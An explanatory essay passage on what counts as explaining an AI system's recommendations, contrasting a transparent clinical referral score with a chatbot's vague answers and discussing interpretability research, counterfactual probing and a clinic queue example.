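A patient needs at least 2 points to be sent to the specialist. One patient is over 65 and has an abnormal tracing, which gives a score of 1.5. The result is still pending for troponin, a blood protein that indicates heart damage. When it comes back raised, the score rises to 2.5 and the nurse sends the patient to the specialist. The physician asks why, and the nurse cites the tracing and the troponin. She can leave out age because those two findings alone make 2 points.

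The clinic then adds a chatbot. When the physician asks what would happen if only the troponin changed, the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Its recommendations may be reasonable, but the staff can't predict how a new result will change them.

According to Pafla and colleagues, access to the model's internals wouldn't solve this. Interpretability researchers need special tools and a lot of skilled labor to explain a single output, and a nurse can't wait for that. The researchers also decide how to group and name features, so they may read their own categories into the model and treat them as discoveries.

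The practical point is hard to deny, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The point about categories is weaker. People chose the label for Haiku's table entry for 6 and 9, but when researchers swapped that entry for another, the model's prediction changed as the labels implied, which it might not have done. "Square" is also a human category, and it correctly explains why Putnam's peg doesn't fit.

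The physician can also go beyond the chatbot's vague reply without studying its internals. She can submit the same notes several times, changing only the troponin result, and see what happens to the recommendation. This gives her a true counterfactual answer about this patient but no rule for the next one, whereas a raised troponin always adds exactly one point to the score. Pafla and colleagues accept that larger systems could become explainable in their sense if developers added parts that users can inspect and edit.

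In another of their examples, a clinic's screen calls ticket 9, then 31, then 27, and patients begin to argue. An AI assistant displays a message that more serious cases have priority, but the arguments continue. Then a clerk announces that there has been a bus accident, the next two calls will be emergencies, and ticket 10 will follow. The patients sit down again. Pafla and colleagues use this example to argue that explanations work by repairing a shared practice rather than reporting inner reasons.

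The clerk's announcement also fits Harding and colleagues' account. She names the cause that helps patients decide whether to wait, and the assistant's message did not. It also matters that her announcement is true. If the screen called ticket 52 after the two emergencies, the patients would return to the desk and have less reason to believe her next announcement.
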